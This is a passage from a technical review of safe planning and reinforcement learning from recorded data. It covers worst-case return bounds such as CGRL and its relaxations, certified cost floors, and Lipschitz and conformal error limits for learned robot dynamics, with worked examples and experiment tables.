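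For learners that experiment, *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) similarly replaces the dimension of the whole space in its guarantees with the zooming dimension, which measures the size of the set of near-optimal actions. In favourable problems, the zooming dimension can be much smaller than the dimension of the whole space.

### A certificate that needs no gap

Adding the jump penalties gives an upper limit on each plan's return, so we can test for optimality using only known quantities. A plan is optimal, whatever ε is, if its guaranteed return is at least as high as the upper limit of every other plan.

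In his thesis, Fonteneau uses a version of this test that removes plans one at a time. It removes a plan if its upper limit is below another plan's guarantee. Every optimal plan remains a candidate, because its upper limit is at least J* and no guarantee exceeds J*.

The linear benchmark shows how much less data this can take. Record both actions at only two states, one with all coordinates at 0.5 and one with all coordinates at 1. That makes four transitions in any number of dimensions. Both states lie on the same diagonal as the starting state, so every reward and penalty is simply d times its value for one coordinate:

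| First action | Recorded states used | Calculation per coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, then 1 | 0.5 − 0.1544 + 1 − 0.1858 | return is at least 1.1598 |
| 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.1544 + 0.5 + 0 | return is at most 1.1544 |

Both plans that start with 0 are ruled out, and the two that remain are optimal. In six dimensions, four transitions are therefore enough to identify an optimal plan, while the optimality theorem needs 618 million on the published grid. But the benchmark is unusually favourable because its Lipschitz constants are exact and the reward rises along the diagonal as fast as L_ρ allows. When a broken trajectory jumps to a state with a higher reward, the increase offsets much or all of the penalty.

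The test often fails when there is little data. In the earlier example with three transitions on a line, the plan (a, b) had the highest guarantee, 2.7, but the plan (c, c) could return as much as 10, so the data don't show that (a, b) is optimal.

With enough data, the test removes every non-optimal plan. The upper limit, like the guarantee, is within C · α* of the true return, so once 2 · C · α* is below ε, the upper limit of every non-optimal plan is lower than the guarantee of an optimal one. In the worst case, a result the user can check therefore requires half the sparsity that the optimality theorem does. Fonteneau proposed collecting new transitions where they would narrow the bounds most. He conjectured that only optimal plans would remain after finitely many additions, but left the proof for later work.

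Computation is the harder problem. CGRL's path search works because it maximises over both plans and broken trajectories. A plan's upper limit, however, is a minimum over broken trajectories, so finding the plan with the highest upper limit means maximising over plans and minimising over trajectories. This no longer reduces to finding a single best path, and checking every plan is infeasible for a problem like puddle world, which has 4²⁵ of them. Fonteneau acknowledges that his sampling method suffers from its computational complexity.

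A looser test avoids the list by capping the best achievable return directly. With N steps to go, the best return from a state changes with the state no faster than L_Q(N), because each plan's return has the same limit. The test can therefore work backwards from the last step. For each action, it takes the lowest upper limit that any recording of that action gives, and then it takes the highest of these values over the actions. No plan's return can exceed the result at the starting state, so the cautious plan is worse than the best plan by at most the difference between this result and the cautious plan's guaranteed return.

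### A certified limit on the best achievable cost

In a paper of November 2026, Khattabi and colleagues calculate a cap of this kind for systems that move in continuous time. They minimise a cost, so their cap is a floor: no controller can achieve a lower cost. The system obeys

rate of change of x = f(x) + G(x) · u

where f is a known polynomial and G is the unknown control matrix, with a Lipschitz bound K. The running cost and the final cost are known polynomials too. The data are finitely many noise-free measurements of the state, the control and the rate of change. The authors also show how to allow for measurement errors of limited size.

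At each state, a set of possible matrices is consistent with the data and K. The method assumes that the most favourable one applies at every moment. The real matrix is always in the set, so the best cost computed this way is never higher than the true best cost. Assuming the worst case would be more useful for safety, but it would turn the problem into a non-convex game between the controller and the unknown matrix, which the paper does not address.

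The calculation looks for a polynomial w(t, x) that satisfies two conditions:

1. Along every motion that the possible matrices allow, the rate of change of w plus the running cost is never negative.
2. At the final time T, w is no greater than the final cost.

By the first condition, w can't fall by more than the running cost accumulated along the way. Adding this up from start to finish and applying the second condition shows that the starting value of w is at most the total cost of any permitted controller. The method therefore searches for the w with the highest starting value, which gives the highest lower bound on that cost. For polynomials of a fixed degree, a standard kind of convex optimisation can find this w, and raising the degree never lowers the bound.

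The convergence theorem requires at least m measurements within a distance δ of every state, where m is the number of control inputs. Being close to the data is not enough, because the controls in these measurements must also point in sufficiently different directions. The constant c measures how different these directions are. Under these conditions, every matrix that the data allow differs from the real one by at most 2 · δ · K · √m / c.

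If the running cost is convex in the control and the optimal cost is finite, the floor rises to the true optimum as δ shrinks to zero. The theorem also compares the floor with any bound w that would be valid if G were known. The loss from not knowing G is at most the product of the matrix error, the horizon T and a factor for how steeply w changes with the state. If the steepness factor stays fixed, this limit grows much more slowly with the horizon than C in the CGRL theorem, which grows exponentially when L_f is above 1. In an unstable system, however, the steepness factor can also grow with the horizon.

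The authors tested the method on two oscillators, a Duffing system with three state variables and a Van der Pol system with two. They took 40 measurements from a pool of 2,000, and compared their controller with one that repeatedly replans using the midpoint of the Lipschitz envelope as its model. Combining the floor with the cost that a controller incurs on the real system gives a limit on how far that controller can be from optimal:

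| Test system | New controller: true excess cost | New controller: certified limit | Midpoint controller: true excess cost | Midpoint controller: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing, polynomial gain | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Duffing, non-polynomial gain | 1.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Duffing, noisy measurements | 4.7% | 20.5% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Van der Pol | 2.7% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 15.9% |

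The true excess is given as a percentage of the optimal cost, while the certified limit is a percentage of the controller's own cost. Most of each certified limit comes from a loose floor, not poor control. The same floor applies to every controller, so the midpoint controller gets the better certificate because it performs better on the real system. Unlike the two-sided test for CGRL, this certificate isn't available before the controller runs, because it depends partly on the cost incurred on the real system.

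Khattabi and colleagues also estimated a worst case by running each controller on five systems that fit the data. Their controller had the lowest cost on all four tests, for example 2.31 against 2.67 on the first Duffing system. Much of this advantage came from better data, because their method chose its 40 measurements while the midpoint controller received random ones. When their method also used random measurements, its worst cost on that Duffing system was 2.80, and it kept its lead only on the Van der Pol system.

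The choice of measurements supports the point about data near the relevant trajectories. After a first calculation, the authors looked for states where the first condition on w held with almost no room to spare, since these states determine the floor. They then added measurements mostly from there. For the Van der Pol system, whose true optimal cost is 3.746, the average floors were:

| Measurements | How chosen | Floor |
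|---|---|---|
| 40 | at random | 2.987 |
| 40 | to fill the largest gaps | 3.041 |
| 40 | where the condition is tightest | 3.158 |
| 200 | at random | 3.152 |

Filling the largest gaps in the data reduces sample sparsity most directly, but it helped much less than measuring where the condition was tightest. The authors conclude that covering the whole state space matters only for the proof. The resources their method needs still grow quickly with the number of state variables, and it can handle only modest datasets.

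## Can the worst case be computed exactly?

CGRL's guaranteed return is valid, but it can be well below a plan's worst return. CGRL adds up penalties along one broken trajectory, and each penalty is based on the worst outcome consistent with a single recording. A compatible environment has to agree with all the recordings at once, which can rule out those outcomes.

Take positions on a line again, with L_f = L_ρ = 1, two steps and a start at 0. The file holds two recordings of action a and one of action b:

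| Action | Recorded state | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| a | −1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| b | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the plan is (a, b). The first recording implies that a takes the system from 0 to a state between 0 and 2, and the second implies that this state is between −2 and 0. Only 0 satisfies both, so the next state must be 0, even though nobody has tried a at 0. The reward for b is then at least 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The reward for a is at least 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the plan's worst return is 7.

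CGRL guarantees only 5.5 (3 − 2 + 5 − 0.5). Its best broken trajectory uses the first recording of a, and the penalties allow for a next state of 2, even though the second recording rules it out.

### From a search over functions to a search over numbers

In their 2011 chapter, Fonteneau and colleagues proved that a search over T states and T rewards gives the same worst return as a search over all compatible environments. The search looks for the most pessimistic run that the data and the bounds permit. It chooses states x̂₀, …, x̂_{T−1} and rewards r̂₀, …, r̂_{T−1} to make r̂₀ + … + r̂_{T−1} as small as possible, subject to these constraints:

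1. The run begins at the true starting state: x̂₀ = x₀.
2. At each step t, for every recording of the planned action, with state s, reward r and next state e: |r̂ₜ − r| ≤ L_ρ · ‖x̂ₜ − s‖ and ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − e‖ ≤ L_f · ‖x̂ₜ − s‖.
3. For any two steps t and t′ that use the same action: |r̂ₜ − r̂ₜ′| ≤ L_ρ · ‖x̂ₜ − x̂ₜ′‖ and ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ′₊₁‖ ≤ L_f · ‖x̂ₜ − x̂ₜ′‖.

The constraints on next states apply only up to x̂_{T−1}, because the state after the last action yields no reward. Every run in a compatible environment satisfies these constraints. Conversely, any list of numbers that satisfies them comes from some compatible environment, because a rule that satisfies a Lipschitz bound at finitely many points can be extended to all other states without breaking the bound. For two steps and two state variables, the four unknowns in the search are the two rewards and the two coordinates of x̂₁.

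The search is still difficult because the problem is not convex. In a convex problem, any point halfway between two permitted solutions is also permitted, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the objective ends at the lowest value. For example, suppose an action earned a reward of 5 at state 0, and L_ρ = 1. A reward of 4 is then possible at both state −1 and state 1. The point halfway between these two solutions is a reward of 4 at state 0, which contradicts the recorded reward of 5.

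A standard optimiser may therefore stop at a run that isn't the worst. The return it finds is then higher than the worst return, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

### Why two steps are already hard

In their 2012 paper on two-step plans, Fonteneau and colleagues showed that the reward constraint in item 3 is redundant, because a solution that minimises the rewards without it still satisfies it. For two steps, removing the constraint splits the problem into two parts. The lowest possible first reward, r̂₀, is the lower bound of the Lipschitz envelope at the starting state.

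The second part, finding the lowest possible second reward, is the difficult one. Each recording of the first action confines x̂₁ to a ball around e with radius L_f · ‖x₀ − s‖. If the second action has only one recording, its reward is lowest at the point that lies in all the balls and is farthest from the state where that action was recorded. On a line, the balls are intervals, and the farthest point is one end of their overlap. In many dimensions, the overlap can have a huge number of corners, and any of them might be the farthest point.

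The authors proved that finding this point is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof shows that a fast method for the farthest-point problem would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard: whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution in which each of d variables takes one of two values, here 0 or 2. The construction has three steps:

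1. Place the recorded state at (1, 1, …, 1) and ask for a point at least √d away from it.
2. Add two balls for each variable. Together with the distance requirement, they keep every coordinate between 0 and 2. The only points of this cube that are √d from its centre are its corners, where every coordinate is 0 or 2.
3. For each inequality, add a ball so large that its surface is almost flat near the cube. It can then contain exactly the corners that satisfy the inequality.

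A point that meets all the requirements exists only if the inequalities have a solution.

The proof doesn't rule out a fast exact method for systems with two or three state variables, because the number of state variables it uses grows with the number of unknowns in the inequalities. It also applies only to computing the worst return of a given plan, which is the inner minimisation. The 2012 paper described the whole planning problem as NP-hard, but the 2013 journal version limited the claim to this minimisation and noted that finding the plan with the best worst return might be easier than computing that return.

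### Two relaxations

Since an exact answer may be out of reach, the next step was to look for better lower bounds. A relaxation drops or weakens some constraints, which cannot raise the minimum, so the result is still a valid guarantee.

The first relaxation keeps one recording for each of the two steps and ignores the rest. What remains is a trust-region problem, the standard name for optimising a quadratic function inside a single ball. Here the solution is simple geometry. The point of a ball farthest from s₁ lies on the line from s₁ through the ball's centre e₀, on the far side. The second reward is therefore at least

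r₁ − L_ρ · ( ‖e₀ − s₁‖ + L_f · ‖x₀ − s₀‖ )

The method computes this for every pair of recordings, keeps the highest value and adds r̂₀. The expression contains the same penalties that CGRL applies to the second reward. The method improves on CGRL only by letting the first reward use a different recording from the one that predicts the next state. In the example, this raises the guarantee from 5.5 to 6. If the same recording is best for both purposes, the two bounds are equal.

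The second relaxation keeps all the recordings but turns the constraints into terms of the objective. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a number that is zero or positive. For the second step, with j running over recordings of the second action and k over recordings of the first, the method minimises

r̂ + Σⱼ μⱼ · [ (r̂ − rⱼ)² − L_ρ² · ‖x̂ − sⱼ‖² ] + Σₖ λₖ · [ ‖x̂ − eₖ‖² − L_f² · ‖x₀ − sₖ‖² ]

over all r̂ and x̂, without constraints. For any pair that satisfies the original constraints, every square bracket is zero or negative, so the whole expression is at most r̂. Its minimum therefore can't exceed the true lowest reward, whatever the multipliers. The method then looks for the multipliers that make this minimum as high as possible.

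This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation. For fixed multipliers, the expression is quadratic in r̂ and x̂. It has a finite minimum, given by an explicit formula, if the sum of the μⱼ is positive and the sum of the λₖ is greater than L_ρ² times the sum of the μⱼ. Fonteneau and colleagues showed that choosing the best multipliers is a conic quadratic program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves in polynomial time.

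In the example, the Lagrangian bound is 7, which equals the exact worst return. The two recordings of a require (x̂ − 1)² ≤ 1 and (x̂ + 1)² ≤ 1. Averaging these gives x̂² + 1 ≤ 1, so x̂ must be 0. The multipliers can combine constraints in this way, while the trust-region method uses only one of them.

Combining constraints can give a looser bound than applying them separately. If the two recordings of a had ended at 0.5 and −0.5, the true limits on x̂ would be −0.5 and 0.5, but the average would only require x̂² ≤ 0.75, or about −0.87 to 0.87. If b were also recorded at 0 instead of 0.5, its reward would be at least 4.5, but the Lagrangian bound would be only about 4.13.

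The authors proved that the order in these examples always holds:

CGRL ≤ trust region ≤ Lagrangian ≤ worst return ≤ actual return

The second inequality follows because setting all but two multipliers to zero gives the trust-region bound for one pair of recordings. The two new bounds lie between CGRL's guarantee and the true return, so they also approach the true return as the gaps in the data shrink. For the same reason, the earlier optimality condition applies to them unchanged.

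### The experiment

Fonteneau and colleagues compared the three bounds on their linear benchmark, using sets of 2i² transitions for each i from 1 to 15. For each size, they arranged one set on a regular grid and drew 100 others uniformly at random.

On the random samples, the Lagrangian bound was on average much tighter than the other two, which were very close together. The plans selected using it also had higher returns on average. On the grids, the bounds followed the proven order, but all three methods led to plans with the same return.

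The grids could show little difference between the methods, because on 11 of the 15, CGRL's guarantee already equals the best achievable return, which can be calculated from the benchmark's definition. Each of these 11 grids contains a recorded state on the diagonal with coordinates between 0.5772 and about 0.686. From there, each jump leads to a state whose higher reward makes up for the penalty, so neither relaxation can improve the result. Random states rarely lie on the diagonal, and a sideways jump incurs a penalty without raising the reward. The Lagrangian method can then do better by combining recordings from different sides.

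The smallest grid also shows that a planner can choose badly even when the worst case is exact. This grid has one recording of each action, at state (1, 1). In a two-step problem with one recording per action, all three bounds equal the worst return. They guarantee 2.31 for plans that start with action 0 and 1.68 for plans that start with 0.1. A cautious planner therefore starts with 0 and gets a return of 2.31, although starting with 0.1 would return 2.94. A better approximation can't correct this mistake, because it comes from the lack of data combined with the cautious rule.

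The gain in return on random data is real evidence, but it is narrow because only the first action matters in this benchmark. Every plan earns either 2.31 or 2.94, so a higher average means the method picked the right first action more often.

### Longer plans

The 2012 paper left plans of three or more steps for later. *Min Max Generalization for Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, 2013) extended both relaxations to any number of steps and proved the same ordering of the bounds. The trust-region version keeps one recording per step and solves the steps in sequence, because the farthest possible state at one step determines the size of the ball at the next. It still improves on CGRL only in the first reward, so the possible gain doesn't grow with the length of the plan.

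With three steps, repeating an action can change the worst case, because the action must follow the same rule each time. Suppose the plan is (a, a, b) and the system starts at 1, with L_f = L_ρ = 1. The file has one recording of a, which leads from 0 to 1, and one of b, at 2. CGRL and the trust-region method both subtract 6 from the recorded rewards. A loss of 6 would require a to move the system from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to −1. But the states 1 and 2 are 1 apart, so with L_f = 1 their next states can be at most 1 apart, not 3. The true worst case subtracts only 4. The paper states that both bounds are exact whenever each action in the plan has a single recording. This is correct for two steps, but the example shows it can fail for three.

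The Lagrangian version keeps the constraints between repeated actions and gives each one a multiplier. It can still be solved in polynomial time for a given plan and is equivalent to semidefinite relaxation, another standard method for problems with quadratic constraints.

Choosing the plan is a separate problem. CGRL's path search finds the best plan and its guarantee together, but the proposed method for the relaxations is to evaluate every possible plan, which is impractical over long horizons. The trust-region bound could avoid this. It differs from CGRL's bound only in the first reward, so the same path search could be run once for each possible first action. The Lagrangian bound doesn't split into scores for separate links, so the path search can't be used for it.

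*Lipschitz Robust Control from Off-Policy Trajectories*, a shorter conference version of the journal paper by Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, identifies very large or continuous action sets as an open extension. Other researchers seem to have built little on this work. The University of Liège's repository lists two Scopus citations of the journal paper, both self-citations.

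## How far from its data can a learned model be trusted?

CGRL and its relaxations plan directly from recorded transitions and use a finite list of actions. Robots usually have continuous controls, and their planners often rely on a fitted model, such as a neural network, that predicts the next state for any state and control. Fitting a model does not by itself limit its error. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) provided a limit by placing a Lipschitz bound on the model's error, and later work on planning near training data builds on theirs.

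### Bounding the error instead of the dynamics

A model g of the true dynamics f has error f − g, which can change much more slowly than f does. For example, if f(x) = 3x + 0.1 sin x and g(x) = 3x, the slope of f reaches 3.1, so a Lipschitz bound on f alone leaves an uncertainty of 1.55 in either direction at a distance of 0.5 from a recorded point. The error is 0.1 sin x, whose slope never exceeds 0.1, so it can change by at most 0.05 over the same distance. If the recorded point is at 0, where the model is exact, the model's prediction at 0.5 is off by at most 0.05.

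The systems that Knuth and colleagues tested included a simulated quadrotor. Its state stays the same when all controls are zero, so the Lipschitz constant of its dynamics is at least 1. They estimated a smaller constant, about 0.216, for the error of their trained model.

A model does not always bring this gain. The error's constant can be as large as the sum of the constants of f and g. A network that oscillates between its training points may fit all of them perfectly and still have an error that changes steeply between them, so the model has to be smooth as well as accurate.

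Bounding a learned model's error requires a limit on how fast that error can change. An engineer may know from physics how fast a machine's dynamics can change, but nobody knows in advance how fast the error of a newly trained network changes. Knuth and colleagues therefore estimate the limit statistically from extra samples, and their guarantee holds only with the probability that the estimate is high enough.

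### The error limit

Take a state and control (x, u) that the model has never seen, and a pair (x̄, ū) from its training data. If L is a Lipschitz bound on the error, then:

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ L · ‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖f(x̄, ū) − g(x̄, ū)‖

The last term is the training error at (x̄, ū), which can be calculated from the recording. Because the distance includes differences in control as well as state, a recording made with one control also bounds the error for a slightly different control. CGRL, by contrast, can only compare transitions that share an action.

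To get a single limit for a whole region, let b be the largest distance from any pair in the region to the nearest training pair, and let e be the largest training error there. Then the model's error anywhere in the region is at most

ε = L · b + e

The quantity b is the sample sparsity of the earlier theorems, now measured over states and controls together.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate the formula with a one-dimensional system, in which a straight line approximates a curved function on the interval from −1 to 2. In this example, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 = 0.186. Gaps in the data contribute only 0.070 of this. The limit for this line would be at least 0.116 even with unlimited data, and only a better-fitting model could bring it below that.

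### The trusted domain

The formula needs a region in which L is valid and b is small. Knuth and colleagues use the union of balls of radius r around the training pairs, which they call the trusted domain. They first discard pairs with unusually large model error, because a single such pair would raise e for the whole domain.

The planner must check that everything within ε of each planned state and control lies inside the trusted domain, because the real system may end up as far as ε from the planned state. This is difficult to check in general, because covering the surroundings of one point may take many overlapping balls.

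The check becomes easy if L is below 1. Every pair in the domain lies within r of a training pair, so b is at most r and ε is at most L · r + e. This is smaller than r whenever

r > e / (1 − L)

If r is larger than ε and a planned pair lies within r − ε of a training pair, then every point within ε of the planned pair lies inside the ball of radius r around that training pair. The planner can check this by measuring the distance to the nearest training pair.

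Suppose L = 0.2 and e = 0.1. Then r must be larger than 0.125. With r = 0.3, ε is at most 0.16, and any pair within 0.14 of a training pair passes the check. If L were 1.2, L · r + e would exceed r for every r, so enlarging the balls would never guarantee that r exceeds ε. The procedure of Knuth and colleagues starts with a small r, estimates L and ε for the resulting domain, and enlarges r until it exceeds ε. If the estimate of L reaches 1, the procedure reports failure.

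### The planner

The planner is a version of the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a standard method that grows a tree of states from the starting state until a branch reaches the goal. It extends the tree as follows:

1. It picks a random state close to the training data and finds the nearest state already in the tree.
2. From that tree state it tries a number of random controls. It rejects a control unless the state and control together lie within r − ε of a training pair.
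3. It predicts the next state with the model. It rejects this state if no recorded state lies within r − ε of it, if an obstacle may lie within ε of it, or if the controller might be unable to correct the system's deviation from the plan.
4. It adds the best of the remaining states to the tree.

The last test in step 3 prevents errors from building up. *SAD-Flower* (2025) shows that without correction, the bound on total error grows with the length of the plan in the same way as CGRL's jump penalties, and grows exponentially if the learned model's Lipschitz constant is above 1.

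### Returning to the plan in one step

Knuth and colleagues avoid this growth with a feedback law. They use a model that is linear in the controls, g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x) · u, where g₀ and g₁ may be any functions of the state. Suppose the plan leads from xₖ to xₖ₊₁, but the real system is in a slightly different state, x̃ₖ. The controller then looks for a new control ũ that satisfies

g₀(x̃ₖ) + g₁(x̃ₖ) · ũ = xₖ₊₁

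This is a system of linear equations in ũ. According to the model, ũ takes the system from its actual state to the planned next state, xₖ₊₁. The model is wrong by at most ε, so the real system arrives within ε of xₖ₊₁. The same argument applies at each step, so the deviation never exceeds ε, however long the plan is.

For example, let the model be g(x, u) = x + 0.5u and let ε be 0.1. The plan moves from 1.0 to 1.2 with u = 0.4. If the system is at 0.93 instead of 1.0, the controller uses ũ = 0.54, because 0.93 + 0.27 = 1.2. A deviation of ε in either direction would change the control by 0.2, so the planner accepts this step only if all controls between 0.2 and 0.6 are permitted.

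The planner has to make this check before it knows where the system will be. It uses Lipschitz bounds on g₀ and g₁ to bound how much the equations can change within ε of the planned state, then calculates the largest correction that may be needed. It rejects the step if that correction could exceed the control limits, or if the equations might have no solution. The same check at the end of the plan shows whether the controller can hold the system near the goal indefinitely.

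The guarantee depends on three estimated constants, one each for f − g, g₀ and g₁. In the experiments, each estimate was meant to be valid with probability 0.975, which gives a probability of about 0.93 that all three are valid. If they are, they are valid for every plan in the domain, so the risk doesn't recur with each run.

The published check leaves a small gap. It ensures that every state-control pair within ε of the planned pair lies inside the trusted domain. During execution, however, the robot starts from a different state and the controller also changes the control, so the executed pair can be more than ε from the planned pair and possibly outside the domain. A 2021 successor to the method adds a margin for the change in control.

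The feedback law also restricts the systems to which the method applies:

- There must be at least as many controls as state variables, or the equations generally have no solution. A robotic arm whose joint speeds are the controls satisfies this, but a car does not.
- The model must be linear in the controls, although the true dynamics need not be. The limit ε itself holds for any model.
- The true dynamics must be deterministic.

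### Three simulated systems

Knuth and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. They compared it with an RRT that used a learned model but skipped the checks on the trusted domain and the feedback law. They gave the RRT an advantage by also letting it use the samples that their method reserved for estimating L.

The first system has two state variables, two controls and wave-shaped dynamics. Its model learned from 9,000 transitions in an L-shaped part of the state space, and the planners had to connect 70 random pairs of start and goal. The second is a quadrotor with six state variables (position and three angles) and six controls. Its model learned from nine million transitions recorded near hovering, and the planners had to connect 100 pairs. The third is a seven-joint Kuka arm simulated in MuJoCo. Its model learned from only 2,475 transitions, taken from an expert's movements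 and small random variations on them, and each planner made 25 runs.

The table gives the largest deviation from the plan in any run:

| System | Guaranteed limit ε | With checks and feedback | With checks, without feedback | Without checks, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 20.92 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 153.26 |
| Arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.142 | 1.265 |

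With checks and feedback, every run stayed within its limit. The limit was almost tight for the 2D system. For the quadrotor, the limit was 0.134, more than ten times the worst deviation, whether that was 0.008 or the 0.011 given in the paper's text.

Without feedback, the system diverged from the 2D plans even though every planned state lay in the trusted domain. Small errors carried it to the edge of the domain and then outside, where the model was no longer accurate. Runs strayed from their plans by 12.8 on average, slightly more than the 10.4 for the simpler planner without feedback. Keeping the plan near the data is therefore not enough for this system.

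Feedback did not help either when the quadrotor followed plans that left the trusted domain. Switching it on raised the average of each run's largest deviation from 4.3 to 10.6. The controller calculates its corrections from the model, so they are wrong where the model is wrong.

In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 plans without a collision, and the arm completed 20. The arm's largest deviation in these tests was 0.107, just below its limit of 0.111. The researchers checked the arm's plans for collisions by sampling random positions near each plan. This check could miss a collision, so it did not guarantee that the arm would avoid obstacles, although no collisions were observed.

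Despite its checks, the full method planned faster than the simpler planner on two systems because it searched only near the data. It averaged 4.5 seconds for the 2D system and 100 seconds for the quadrotor, compared with 17 seconds and 15 minutes. For the arm it was slower, averaging 1.6 seconds compared with 0.2. The researchers suspect that the simpler planner found quick routes there by exploiting errors in the model.

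### Systems with fewer controls than states

A car's state includes its position, heading and speed, but a driver controls only the steering and the acceleration. If the car is too far to the left, no control can return it to its planned position in one step, so it has to steer back gradually. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) extended the method to such systems, in continuous time.

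A contracting controller replaces the one-step correction and makes the distance between the real path and the planned path shrink exponentially at some rate λ. Model error keeps pushing the system away from the plan while the controller pulls it back. If the push never exceeds d, the distance settles at d/λ or less in the simplest case. The region within this distance of the plan is called a tube, and the plan is safe if the whole tube avoids obstacles.

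In earlier work on contracting controllers, the limit d was one number for the whole space. Chou and colleagues used a limit that varies from place to place. At a planned state and control, the model's error is at most m, the smallest value over all training pairs of

L · (distance to the training pair) + (error at the training pair)

The real system is not exactly on the plan. If it is a distance s away, the controller may change the control by up to δ · s, where δ describes how strongly the controller reacts. The error at the pair actually executed is then at most m + L · (1 + δ) · s, so in the simplest case:

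rate of change of s ≤ m − (λ − L · (1 + δ)) · s

A deviation from the plan therefore gives the controller an error to remove and also takes the system to places where the model may be less accurate. If λ is larger than L · (1 + δ), the tube settles at a width of m / (λ − L · (1 + δ)). If λ is smaller, the calculated tube keeps growing.

The full method can stretch distances differently in different directions and places, so it multiplies L by a factor for this distortion. For the paper's quadrotor, which has six state variables and only two controls, the published constants are λ = 0.09, L = 0.007 and δ = 1.96, and the distortion factor is about 7.3. L · 7.3 · (1 + δ) is therefore about 0.15, which exceeds λ. The guarantee still holds for a finite plan, because the planner calculates the tube along each branch and rejects any branch whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain.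 But the tube can widen as the plan gets longer, whereas the limit ε in the 2020 method does not grow.

Chou and colleagues also add a term to the usual average error in the training loss. It penalises the steepest change in error between any two training pairs in a batch, which helps keep L small. They choose r more carefully too. An r that is too small may split the trusted domain into separate pieces with no safe path between them, while one that is too large includes places where the model is poor and the controller may no longer contract. They start from the smallest r that connects all the data and enlarge it as long as doing so leaves more room for the tubes.

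The experiments separate two parts of the method that the 2020 comparison had tested together. Four alternative planners either used a cruder error limit or ignored the trusted domain. The test systems were a car with four state variables, the six-variable quadrotor, and a simulated rope of ten links. The rope has 22 state variables and two controls, because the robot moves only one end of it, and the data came from three demonstrations with small variations. The table shows how often the real system left its calculated tube:

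| Error limit and region allowed | Car, 50 trials | Quadrotor, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying limit, inside the trusted domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Varying limit, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last row shows why the domain matters even when the planner accounts for distance from the data. The researchers estimated L inside the trusted domain, and the error can change much faster outside it. The third row shows the disadvantage of using a single error limit for the whole domain. For the quadrotor, the limit was so large that no plan's tube could fit inside the domain. The rope's limit was too small, because the error between training points can exceed the error at any of them.

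### Physical robots

The methods of 2020 and 2021 both assume noise-free data. With noise, nearly identical states and controls can lead to clearly different results, so the estimated slope has no upper limit. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) found that the estimated Lipschitz constant of the error was infinite on all three of their noisy systems. They instead trained a second network to predict the largest error at each state and control, and added a small constant to cover its mistakes. They kept the trusted domain and the contracting controller.

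In hardware tests, a small CrazyFlie drone flew 20 plans three times each and always stayed inside the tube around its planned path. When it followed plans made without tubes or a trusted domain, every flight ended early because the drone had strayed more than 0.2 from its planned position. A wheeled Jackal robot drove 8 plans three times each among barrels without a collision. With a planner that checked only the path for obstacles and ignored the tube, the robot hit a barrel in 40% of runs. The full planner never routed the robot across a patch of artificial rough ground, where the predicted error was larger and the tubes became too wide.

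### Calibrated errors in place of a Lipschitz constant

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the tubes but get the error limit from conformal prediction. This method runs the system on cases the model did not train on, records an error for each, sorts the errors, and takes one of the largest as the limit. If the next case comes from the same source as these calibration cases, its error will probably not exceed that limit. The method needs no Lipschitz constant for the error.

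Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) combined conformal prediction with a contracting controller in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. In their first test, on a simulated system with three state variables, they ran 540 calibration trajectories and recorded the largest model error along each. For a 95% guarantee, they took the 514th smallest of these values as d and built a tube whose width is proportional to d/λ. Of 245 new trajectories, 96.7% stayed inside the tube. *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) applies the same combination to a walking robot whose planner uses a simplified model of its body.

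A calibrated limit covers only plans that arise in the same way as the calibration plans, so it may fail when a planner picks out the plans about which the model is too optimistic. A valid Lipschitz bound, by contrast, covers every plan in the trusted domain, however the planner found it. Wei and colleagues point out that even narrowing the permitted region to make room for the tube can make new plans differ from the calibration plans, and they suggest calibrating again afterwards.

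*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) accounts for the planner's choice of controls by calibrating on whole planning problems, each with its own start, goal and obstacles. The error for each problem is the largest deviation over all control sequences that the model predicts will succeed, so it bounds the deviation of whichever one the planner picks. The method then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by the calibrated amount, and any ordinary planner can solve the resulting problem.

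Researchers can run only a finite selection of the successful control sequences on the real system, so the planner may find one that is worse than any they tried. The probability is also an average over planning problems, so a robot that succeeds on 95% of them may still fail every time on one particular kind.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which Chou co-wrote, applies calibrated limits to robots that see only camera images, a next step that Chou and colleagues had named in 2021. One network compresses recent images into a list of numbers that serves as the state, and a second network predicts how this state changes. Conformal prediction provides an error limit that varies with state and control. It also provides an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. This ellipsoid replaces the trusted domain, and the whole tube must stay inside it.

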